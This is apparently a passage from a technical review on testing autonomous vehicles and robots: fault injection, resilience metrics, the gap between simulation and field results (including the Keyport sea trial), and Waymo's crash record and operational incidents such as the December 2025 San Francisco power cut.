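Ready-made tools cover many common faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) comes with an open-source toolkit that groups sensor faults into five categories, such as hardware and environmental faults, and offers up to four levels of severity. The toolkit applies faults in bursts that last several camera or sensor frames, because real faults often persist. *FaultGene* (2026) delays sensor messages, shifts the sensors' assumed positions, and flips single bits inside the processors.

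A less structured method is to send a system abnormal inputs, such as out-of-range sensor readings, until it does something unsafe. NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems* describes ASTAA, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre that does this through the system's external connections, so it suits systems whose internal workings testers can't see.

The timing of a fault can matter as much as its type. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a simulated car tolerated a delayed sensor signal during the first 120 seconds of a drive. Between 175 and 375 seconds, the same type of fault caused engine-speed errors that violated the safety requirements, so a test that injected the fault only at the start would have missed these violations.

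Each disturbed run needs an undisturbed one for comparison, because performance also varies for other reasons. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), a study of programs that manage power grids, measures the area between the two performance curves. In a simulator, the tester can give both runs the same random seed, so that most of the difference comes from the disturbance.

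The tester must then repeat each test enough times to catch rare breakdowns. Five runs have a 59% chance of missing a breakdown that happens 10% of the time, while a hundred runs have a 95% chance of including one that happens 3% of the time. Besides the average score, the report should show the spread of scores, the worst runs, and how often the system never recovered. *Multi-Level Damage-Aware Graph Learning for Resilient UAV Swarm Networks* (2025), which tests drone swarms after half the drones are lost, gives both the share of runs that restore communication within a time limit and the average time they take. If it gave only the average time, a swarm that recovers in 10 seconds but only 60% of the time could look better than one that always recovers in 20 seconds.

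### NASA's rover study

Hulse and Irshad, at NASA's Ames Research Center, tested how much a hand-written list of faults leaves out. Their simulated rover follows an L-shaped line on the ground. If the rover strays more than a metre from the line, it can no longer detect the line, and the run counts as a crash.

They described faults in the rover's drive with three variables: friction, power reaching the wheels, and drift to one side. Every fault occurred halfway through the turn. They compared a few faults chosen by hand, such as a blocked wheel or a loss of power, with combinations of a few set values for each variable and with a fine grid covering each variable's whole range. A clustering algorithm sorted the runs by where the rover ended up, producing six groups plus a category for outliers.

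| Choice of faults | Scenarios | Categories found | Categories with a crash | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 5 | 3 of 7 | 1 | 0.24 seconds |
| A few set values | 35 | 5 of 7 | 5 | 0.96 seconds |
| Full range | 1,099 | 7 of 7 | 7 | 35.1 seconds |

Most of the 1,099 scenarios were near-duplicates, and in 919 of them the rover stopped close to where the fault occurred. But the fine grid also showed that at certain values of drift the rover turned round and followed the line backwards, a behaviour nobody had put on the list.

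An engineer who had seen only the hand-picked faults might design the rover to shut down whenever it strays too far from the line, but a rover driving backwards along the line would never trigger that rule. Hulse and Irshad suggest comparing the rover's position with where it should be at that time, which would catch both problems.

The study supports the claim that people cannot list all the failures, but its method still requires judgement. Hulse and Irshad had to choose the three variables and set ranges wide enough to include real faults without filling the results with impossible ones. They also had no probabilities for the faults, so they couldn't say whether the backwards rover was a serious risk.

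Computing time also grows quickly. Adding three more fault variables with ten values each, and trying ten moments of injection, would multiply the number of scenarios by 10,000. Running them all would take four days with the rover's simple simulation and about 21 years with one that needs a minute per run. Hulse and Irshad recommend smarter searches, including adaptive stress testing, so testers need the same tools to measure resilience as to find rare failures.

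### Household robots and a drone team

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compares ten programs that use language models to plan a robot's household chores. The experimenters ran 400 simulated tasks and disturbed them by changing objects, physical conditions or instructions. Recovery cost measures the extra planning, movement and delay before the robot is back on track, relative to the work that remained. Stress capacity, a form of margin, is the highest severity of disturbance, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which a program still meets minimum standards.

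| Program | Success rate | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Stress capacity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.85 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.66 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.50 |

CoPAL and Reflexion succeeded about equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost was nearly five times as high. A tester who recorded only success would have no reason to prefer CoPAL. No program was best on every measure, and improving a program on one measure often made it worse on another. For example, a change meant to help a program under heavy stress raised its recovery cost from 37 to 100.

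A drone experiment shows how a good recovery score can make a weak system look strong. In *Resilient Topology-Aware Coordination for Dynamic 3D UAV Networks under Node Failure*, Lai (2026) simulated four drones that provide mobile coverage to 140 people, with help from a ground station. At step 100, one randomly chosen drone failed. The others rearranged themselves and restored more than 90% of the earlier coverage within 15 steps.

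In the crowded urban setting, however, coverage during training was only about 35% to 45%. If the team restores 90% of a 40% coverage level, it serves 36% of users. Its score is 0.90 relative to its own earlier performance but 0.36 relative to full coverage. The recovery formula therefore divides by full performance. Both scores are useful, since the first shows how well the team handled the loss and the second shows the share of users it serves.

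### Whose disturbances count

A resilience score depends on the disturbances in the test. Bychkov calculates scores for two designs of a roadside computer that analyses data for passing vehicles. One runs a small model on site. The other, a hybrid, uses a larger model in the cloud and switches to the small one within 50 milliseconds if the connection drops. The score combines how severe a disturbance each function can withstand with how fast it recovers. If the only disturbance is a lost connection, the on-site design scores a perfect 1.00 and the hybrid 0.945. When faults that reduce accuracy are added, the on-site design falls to 0.40 because its small model was already barely accurate enough, while the hybrid stays at 0.945. Bychkov assumed many of these values, but the reversal doesn't depend on their exact size.

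Bychkov proposes fixing the set of disturbances before comparing designs and publishing it with the score. This makes the comparison fair, but the set can still be incomplete. A regulator could also keep some disturbances secret so that developers cannot prepare for them individually.

Secret disturbances would also test the central claim of resilience engineering, that a system that copes well with known trouble will also cope with unknown trouble. There is little evidence for this. In the household experiment, the programs' strengths differed from one measure to the next, and the on-site computer was unaffected by one disturbance but could not cope with another. Both cases suggest that coping is a collection of separate abilities. If so, a high score against lost signals is good evidence of how a system will handle lost signals from any cause, but weak evidence of how it will handle misleading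 ones.

### Good recovery and frequent failure

A system can recover well and still fail often. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost of the ten household programs but succeeded in fewer than four out of ten tasks. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) distinguishes reliability, which concerns the chance of avoiding failure, from resilience, which concerns what happens during and after a disruption.

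Bychkov shows how to combine them. If failures arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour and recovery takes R hours on average, the share of time in which the system works is

1 / (1 + λR).

Availability, the share of time a system works, exposes a system that fails constantly, but it can still mislead. A vehicle that fails every 10 hours and recovers in one minute works 99.8% of the time. So does a vehicle that fails every 1,000 hours and takes 100 minutes to recover. If each failure carries the same risk of a collision, the first vehicle is 100 times as dangerous. Yet the first vehicle may be the better choice for a survey that can tolerate short gaps but not long ones. The failure rate and the recovery time therefore both belong in the test report.

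Measures of margin can also help estimate the failure rate. Bychkov multiplies how often each kind of disturbance occurs by the chance that it exceeds what the system can withstand, then adds the results. If the sonar cuts out once in 100 hours, and 5% of the gaps last longer than the vehicle can tolerate, this fault alone causes a failure about once in 2,000 hours. The tester can find the longest gap the vehicle can tolerate by injecting a modest number of faults, without waiting thousands of hours for natural ones. But the frequency of sonar faults has to come from operating records, and the sum leaves out every kind of disturbance that nobody has recorded.

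Some failures have no recovery to measure. If an unusual event confuses a driverless taxi and it stops, a tester can time how long it takes to start again. A recovery score is meaningless after a fatal collision, so the important measure is how often such collisions happen.

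## Whether results from simulation hold in the field

Fatal collisions are usually too rare to count before release, so testers use simulation to estimate how often they will happen. Mapping the failure boundary and searching for rare failures also depend on simulation. Most of the evidence for these methods, including Intelligent Resilience Testing, comes from simulated systems. Those who prefer to count failures in operation doubt that these results hold in the field.

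The simulation gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the field. It can cause engineers to waste time on failures that happen only in simulation, and it can put a failure boundary in the wrong place, which misleads an operator who is deciding when to launch. Failures that happen only in the field are the worst, because more simulated testing would never reveal them.

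### The Keyport sea trial

In November 2017, the APL team took scenarios generated by RAPT, their boundary-search tool, to a US Navy test range at Keyport. Mullins describes this as the first use of search-based testing to design field tests. The vehicle was an Iver2, about 1.5 metres long and weighing 27 kilograms. The team reduced the simulated mission to 13 parameters, including the start time, the starting battery charge and the positions of several no-go areas, and shrank the operating area so that each run would take less than half an hour.

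The Iver2 had no sonar for detecting obstacles, and the team could not put large obstacles in the water. The obstacles were therefore only areas on a map, and a simulated sonar reported them to the vehicle's software during the run.

RAPT generated 150,000 scenarios, of which about 123,000 ran successfully. The simulated vehicle completed its mission in 93% of them but broke a safety rule in 57%. Most boundary pairs differed only in whether the vehicle clipped a no-go area or just missed it. Mullins therefore searched a more detailed set of 66 scores and chose five pairs, each testing a different behaviour. The range allowed 24 runs, enough to test all ten scenarios twice with four to spare.

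Before the trial, the team simulated 2,000 small random variations of each of the ten chosen scenarios. In the original results, the nearest known boundaries were 0.25 to 0.34 away from the scenarios on the normalised scale. The new runs revealed boundaries within about 0.1 of nine of them.

Some of these boundaries were unexpected. The team had chosen pair 2 to test whether the vehicle would abandon a waypoint, but a slight change in fuel also determined whether it resumed its survey after surfacing to transmit data. Around pair 3, several boundaries lay side by side, and a very small change in the length of the transmission window could raise the number of survey areas completed from one to three. Pair 4 was similarly sensitive, so the team prepared spare versions of both pairs with the two tests further apart.

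In the water, the currents had almost no relation to the tide data the team had been given, and the vehicle moved at a different speed than in the simulation.

| Pair | Behaviour that changes across the boundary | Result in the water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the vehicle enters a no-go area near its first waypoint | As predicted |
| 2 | Whether it abandons a waypoint that is too close to a no-go area | Decision as predicted, but a different route afterwards |
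| 3 | How much of the survey it finishes before leaving to transmit | Both tests on the same side until adjusted |
| 4 | Whether it resumes the survey after transmitting | Both tests on the same side until adjusted |
| 5 | Whether it transmits before surveying, which saves fuel | As predicted, but run only once because of bad weather |

For pair 3, the team lengthened the transmission window in one test and shortened it in the other. For pair 4, they reduced the starting battery charge in one test. This moved the test to the intended side of the boundary, but the vehicle turned for home earlier than in the original simulation.

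### Behaviours and positions at Keyport

Simulation predicted the types of behaviour better than the positions of the boundaries. All five changes of behaviour occurred in the water, but two boundaries had moved so far that both tests fell on the same side. An engineer could use such results to fix software that heads for a waypoint too close to a no-go area, but an operator could not rely on them for the minimum battery charge needed to finish a survey.

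Five pairs are also too few for a precise estimate. If three out of five boundaries separate their tests without adjustment, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Mullins concludes that the team predicted every behaviour, either in the original search or in the preliminary study. This is weaker than predicting how each run would end, because thousands of variations around a scenario can include several behaviours, any of which would count as a match.

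Mullins describes the gap as an "execution bias" that shifted all the boundaries in a similar way. If so, a few field runs could measure the shift and correct the whole map. For example, if the sensor-placing vehicle failed half the time at 4.6 metres per second instead of 5, the tester would move the whole curve down by 0.4 metres per second. Mullins suggests building a tool to automate such corrections. But wrong tide data probably doesn't cause a constant shift, because the error in the current depends on the time of day.

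The trial left out some of the hardest problems. The team chose boundaries they expected to be reproducible and excluded those caused by random software faults, which would have needed more time in the water to test. Because the sonar was simulated, they could not test whether the vehicle would detect a real obstacle. All ten scenarios were near boundaries found in simulation, so the trial provides little evidence about failures in conditions that the simulation classified as safe.

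### Simulators that give inconsistent results

Even within a simulator, repeating the same test may give different results. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each with the driving program TF++. The number of rule violations varied between runs in 96 of the scenarios, or 44%. In one motorway scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes pulled ahead, cut in and caused a severe crash. In another run, it was slightly further back when it cut in, so the collision was gentler and the test car finished its route.

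All 220 scenarios varied to some degree between runs. In 217 of them, runs began to diverge within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests the problem usually lies in how CARLA sets up a scenario. A simpler simulator, MetaDrive, gave different outcomes in only three of 1,000 scenarios, although it ran a different driving program on different roads.

The 44% figure includes scenarios that failed in every run but with a varying number of violations. But ten runs can easily miss a rare outcome, so some scenarios that seemed stable may not be.

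Variation between repeated simulator runs can distort a failure map, because a car that crashes in three CARLA runs out of ten won't necessarily have a failure probability p(x) of about 0.3 on the road. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) examined five test set-ups in two simulators. They found that inconsistent results were common and could significantly affect randomised searches for failures.

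One proposed remedy is to run each test in more than one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritizes tests that have the same outcome in different simulators, on the assumption that these are more reliable. This should remove many false alarms, but it can discard real failures that only the more realistic simulator reproduces.

Evidence from November 2026 suggests that disagreement between simulators is a serious problem when one is much simpler than the other. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared fast simulators, which give the driving software perfect information about its surroundings, with slower ones that model sensors or physics in detail. The fast and slow simulators agreed on 79% of scenarios for one driving system and 62% for another, but nearly all the agreement was on successes. Both simulators reported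 a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

The difference was greatest when another car cut in. In searches of equal length, the fast simulator ran an average of 613 tests and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. The detailed simulator ran 320 tests and found 129 failures.

Sorokin and colleagues trained a model to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the fast one only when the model predicted agreement. This method found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time. But when they reran a sample of the fast simulator's passing tests in the detailed one, 20% failed for one driving system and 16% for the other. Both percentages compare one simulator with another, so they don't include errors that both simulators share.

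A tester might try to allow for the gap between simulation and the field by making simulated conditions harsher than real ones. That works only if a system that passes a hard test also passes easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined eight open autopilots and found that most could pass a hard test but fail an easier one.

### Simulated and real failures compared

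Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated tests with runs of a real car on a test track. They built a detailed digital copy of the track from laser scans and photographs. In the scenario, the car turned right while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and went on. A dummy stood in for the pedestrian on the real track. The tests varied when the pedestrian set off, how far it walked before hesitating and how long it waited.

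Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. (These percentages require at least eight and 15 tests, respectively.) A test that was unsafe in simulation was about nine times as likely to be unsafe on the track as one that was safe in simulation, so the simulation was a good way to choose track tests.

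The same figures are less reassuring for a system close to release. Suppose ten of 1,000 scenarios are unsafe in simulation. At these rates, about six of the ten would be unsafe on the track, but so would about 66 of the 990 that seemed safe. More than 90% of the real failures would then be in scenarios that seemed safe in simulation. The true proportion may be much lower, because most of the 990 would probably be further from danger than the scenarios tested on the track. Testers can find out only if they also take scenarios that seemed safe in simulation to the track.

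Later comparisons have had similar results. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports that field flights of small drones reproduced four of six faults found in simulation. The other two involved the geofence, which keeps a drone inside a permitted area, and the failsafe, which takes over when something goes wrong. These are especially useful to test in simulation because testing them in flight is risky.

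Engineers interviewed for *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) said the simulated failures they saw matched failures of real robots, though one would still have repeated the tests on a real robot. Their judgement is weaker evidence than running the same tests in simulation and on a real robot, because people recognise a familiar failure more easily than they notice a missing one.

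How well simulation works also depends on what is being tested. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that practitioners from several companies said a simulator could be good enough for testing planning and control but unsuitable for testing perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. Shadows, reflections and the properties of materials are especially hard to reproduce. This is consistent with Keyport, where the simulation predicted the software's decisions fairly well but the currents poorly.

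A simulator can also be right on average and wrong about individual runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, discusses world models, which are neural networks that predict the outcome of each action a robot takes and can therefore replace a conventional simulator. One study used more than 1,600 real trials to check how well such a model ranked eight versions of a robot's control program. Another measured how closely a model's predictions matched real results for each program, but not for each run. A good ranking helps a developer choose which version to release, but a failure map is accurate only if the simulator gets the right result at each point.

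### Correcting simulation with a few field runs

Some recent methods accept that the simulator is wrong and measure its average error. The tester runs the system in the field under n sets of conditions drawn from the operational profile, and simulates the same n sets. The tester then simulates N more sets without running them in the field. Let yᵢ be 1 if field run i fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let sᵢ be the simulated result under the same conditions. The estimated failure rate is

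(1/N) Σ sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ).

Prediction-powered inference estimates the failure rate in the field by taking the failure rate in the extra simulations and adding the average difference between field and simulation results. The estimate is right on average, however bad the simulator is, if the tester chooses the field runs at random.

Suppose the sensor-placing vehicle makes 100 field runs, and the paired results are as follows.

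| | Fails in the field | Succeeds in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 2 |
| Succeeds in simulation | 6 | 80 |

In 100 runs each, the vehicle failed 18 times in the field and 14 times in simulation, so the correction is +4 percentage points. If it fails in 12% of 10,000 extra simulations, the corrected estimate is 12% + 4% = 16%. Its standard error is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for the field runs alone. Reaching the same precision without simulation would take about 186 field runs. The extra simulations alone would give an estimate of 12% with a standard error of 0.3 points, but that standard error doesn't account for the simulator's error.

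A closely related method, control variates, gives the simulated results a weight chosen to minimise the variance. With the best weight, the variance of the field-only estimate is multiplied by

1 − ρ² N/(N + n),

where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. In the example ρ is 0.71, and the standard error falls slightly further, to 2.7 points. Even with unlimited simulation, each paired run is worth only 1/(1 − ρ²) ordinary field runs.

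| Correlation ρ | Value of one paired run, in field runs |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 |

The best published result is for self-driving cars. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how close a car came to other vehicles at junctions. Using 138 real runs, each paired with a simulation, and 781 extra simulations, it produced an estimate as precise as one from 807 real runs. The simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.995, but the simulator reconstructed scenes from recordings of real drives, and the same driving software controlled the car in both. A simulator that has to invent new traffic would probably do worse.

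Luo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between a four-legged robot's simulated and real errors in following speed commands, and simulation gave almost no benefit. They then trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6%, partly because training used 50 of the 200 paired runs.

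*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72 between simulated and real results, adding up to 700 simulations reduced the number of hardware trials needed by just over 25%. For a second control program, tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When the hardest position was left out, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. The simulations captured the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but didn't predict the smaller differences among the easy ones.

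The correlation therefore depends on the mix of conditions as well as on the simulator. A correlation measured over a wide range of conditions may not hold in a narrow band around the failure boundary. Badithela and colleagues also warn that the usual confidence intervals for control variates can be too narrow with few paired runs. Their own intervals are valid for any number of runs.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to delicate robot tasks, using simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones. All these studies aim to estimate average performance, and their methods help much less with rare failures. If a vehicle fails once in 100,000 runs, 100 field runs will almost certainly include no failure. If the paired simulations include none either, the correction is zero and the estimate is the same as the simulator's. The field runs alone show only that the failure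 rate is probably below 3%. Correcting the average also does not move the failure boundary to the right place, because the simulator's errors may vary across the test space.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A larger version of the Keyport trial could show whether simulation results hold in the field for failures common enough to observe. The testers of the sensor-placing vehicle would publish their simulated p(x) before going to sea and agree not to adjust any scenario afterwards.

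Testers would first measure how far the boundary had moved between simulation and the field. With a 10-metre scatter, about 96 runs near the midpoint of the curve would locate the boundary to within 0.25 metres per second. Repeating this in four settings, such as shallow and deep water at two times of day, would take 384 runs. If the boundary moved by the same amount each time, testers could correct a simulated map with a few field runs. If it moved by different amounts, they could use the map to predict the kinds of failure to expect, but not where they begin.

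The testers would also make 300 field runs under conditions drawn from the operational profile, using only conditions where the simulated failure probability is below 0.1%. If no run failed, they could be 95% confident that the true failure rate in those conditions was below 1%. Several failures would show that the simulation was missing real dangers, as people who prefer to count failures suspect.

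In every run, the testers would record the actual water current and the vehicle's speed through the water, then repeat the simulation with the measured current. If the new simulation matched the field result, the error was in the original current data. If it did not, and the simulated and measured speeds still differed, the testers would suspect the vehicle model first. At Keyport both the current data and the vehicle model were wrong, which makes their effects hard to separate.

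The whole experiment would take 684 runs, about 28 times as many as the Keyport team had. If each run took half an hour, three vehicles working eight hours a day could finish in about two weeks. The experiment still couldn't measure failure rates much lower than one in 100 runs, so a claimed rate of one in a million would depend on simulation until a fleet had operated long enough to check it.

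## Whether a good average record is enough for release

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, enough for analysts to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Its cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and people who think a good average is enough for release cite this record. Over the past year or so, though, its cars have also delayed an ambulance, driven past stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes. Critics of that view cite these incidents, most of which involved no crash and so don't appear in the crash record.

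### The record through June 2026

Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark, the number of crashes that local drivers would have had over the same distance. It publishes the differences as totals and percentages, and the counts in this table are calculated from those figures.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
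| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |

The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. The 95% reduction is imprecise because it is based on only three crashes. If the expected 58 is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

More than half of the expected serious crashes come from San Francisco, where human drivers would have had about 32 and Waymo had two. In Atlanta, Waymo had none, but human drivers would have had only about two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no serious crashes there.

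Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. But its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three crashes in that count were fatal.

### The insurance institute's study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. They started with the crash reports that companies must file with the federal regulator. Many of these reports describe trivial contacts. They read the description of each incident between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

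Of 372 Waymo incidents with no driver in the car, 64 counted as crashes in the comparison with human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (confidence interval 60% to 75%). The method depends on judgement, but only a very large error would change the conclusion, because about 203 of the 372 incidents would have had to count for the two rates to match.

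Austin was the exception, with 3.60 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.48 for human drivers. Waymo's figure is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles, so its true rate could have been from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the period. That is weak evidence, because human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over the same distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have had none about a third of the time.

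### How the human benchmarks are built

Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while a driverless car's sensors record almost every contact. Waymo's analysts build their human benchmark from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the places where its taxis operate, excluding freeways. They multiply the injury benchmark by about 1.5 to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. They make no such correction for serious injuries, so that comparison is probably slightly biased against Waymo.

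Comparisons of driverless taxis with human drivers also allow for where the taxis drive. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and one in its suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, the city's average is 1.6. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a rate of 3.1. The adjustment is fair, but it can nearly double the benchmark, so critics have good reason to examine it.

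Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment, and they used whole urban areas. Their human injury rates are therefore much lower than Waymo's.

| Injury crashes | Human rate per million miles, Waymo's benchmark | Human rate per million miles, Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's reduction by its own figures | Waymo's reduction by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% | 77% |
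| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% | 76% |
| All locations | 3.77 | 1.49 | 82% | 81% |

The correction for unreported crashes is enough to explain the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco the two rates differ by a factor of five, probably because Waymo's taxis concentrate in the densest streets. Yet the overall reductions are almost the same, partly because Teoh and colleagues also applied a stricter test to Waymo's own crashes. Even if Waymo's San Francisco benchmark for serious crashes were five times too high, the expected total would fall only from 58 to about 32, which is still more than ten times the number of serious crashes Waymo had.

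A harder question is which human drivers to compare autonomous vehicles with. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe". Streetsblog USA (2026) called the bar "way too low" in a headline. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Its closest substitute is a comparison with insurance claims for recent car models, which have better safety features. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars.

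Empty taxis also make the injury record look better. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes had nobody inside, and a crash injures fewer people when one vehicle is empty. This can't explain the whole result, because airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on ordinary city streets. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) estimates that the cars prevent one serious crash every eight days. At that rate, if human drivers took over all those trips for a year while regulators waited for better evidence, there would be about 46 more serious crashes.

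### Passing 275 million miles

Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week by mid-2026, so it would have passed the 275 million miles required by RAND's test in early July. But the test also requires those miles to be free of deaths, and Waymo's figures don't show whether they were.

RAND's national death rate is also a poor match for city taxis. It counts deaths per mile, whereas a fleet's record counts how often its vehicles are in a fatal crash. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. In the institute's data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough, and a fleet would average about six in 271 million miles. If none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, a fleet as dangerous as human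 drivers would have had only a one-in-400 chance of having so few fatal crashes. If all three were fatal, the chance would be 15%.

The larger problem is that many different software and hardware versions drove those miles. Waymo pools their results because separating them would leave too little data for each version.

Suppose one version covers 24 million miles in six weeks without a serious crash. Human drivers would have about five over that distance, so the record would be good evidence that the version is safer than they are, but poor evidence that it is as safe as the previous version. At Waymo's average rate, the expected number of serious crashes in six weeks is 0.27. For a version five times as dangerous, it is 1.3, which still leaves a 27% chance of having none.

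### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests came so close together that a backlog formed. Cars stopped in the road while they waited for an answer.

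Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages, The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported from a city hearing in March 2026. Just over 800 taxis entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled taxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

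The city could not easily get help either. One emergency dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo had 70 remote assistants for a fleet of about 3,000 cars.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts crashes per mile, so it leaves out harms such as ambulance delays. A patient who waits 40 minutes for an ambulance may suffer as much as a crash victim.

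### One cause, many cars

The usual mileage calculations assume that cars fail independently of one another. That assumption did not hold during the power cut, because hundreds of cars met the same condition at once and all depended on the same group of people.

Suppose a remote assistant takes one minute to answer a request. On an ordinary evening, a car that asks for help gets an answer almost immediately. If 800 cars ask at once, 70 assistants need more than 11 minutes to answer them all, and by then the first cars have reached another dark traffic signal and rejoined the queue. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, also noted that some taxis were blocking others, so workers might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

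The average number of failures doesn't show how likely many cars are to fail at once. Imagine 800 cars that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on any evening, so that on average 0.8 cars stall per evening. If they stall independently, the chance that ten or more stall on the same evening is below one in 10 million. If they stall only when a power cut stops them all, and a power cut happens on one evening in 1,000, the average is the same, but the city will sooner or later have 800 stalled cars at once.

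Shared causes also reduce the amount of evidence in a record. If the outcomes of m cars in the same event have a correlation of ρ with one another, they provide as much information about the average as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cars. With 800 cars and a correlation of only 0.1, the answer is about ten. The 7,000 crossings were a substantial test of how one car handles a dark junction. As a test of whether the support system could cope with a large power cut, they amounted to a single trial, which it failed.

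### School buses, floods and closed lanes

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The new software could classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and move the car off to clear the road. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

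Education Week (2026) reported that the school district in Austin had documented 23 illegal passes, some of them after the update. One of the later passes had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the US accident investigator. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers are a low standard for comparison here too.

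An update introduced the school bus fault, but a weakness can also go unnoticed for years. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40-mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the resulting recall, which covers 3,791 vehicles and every version of the system since March 2022. Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from fast roads where flooding was likely.

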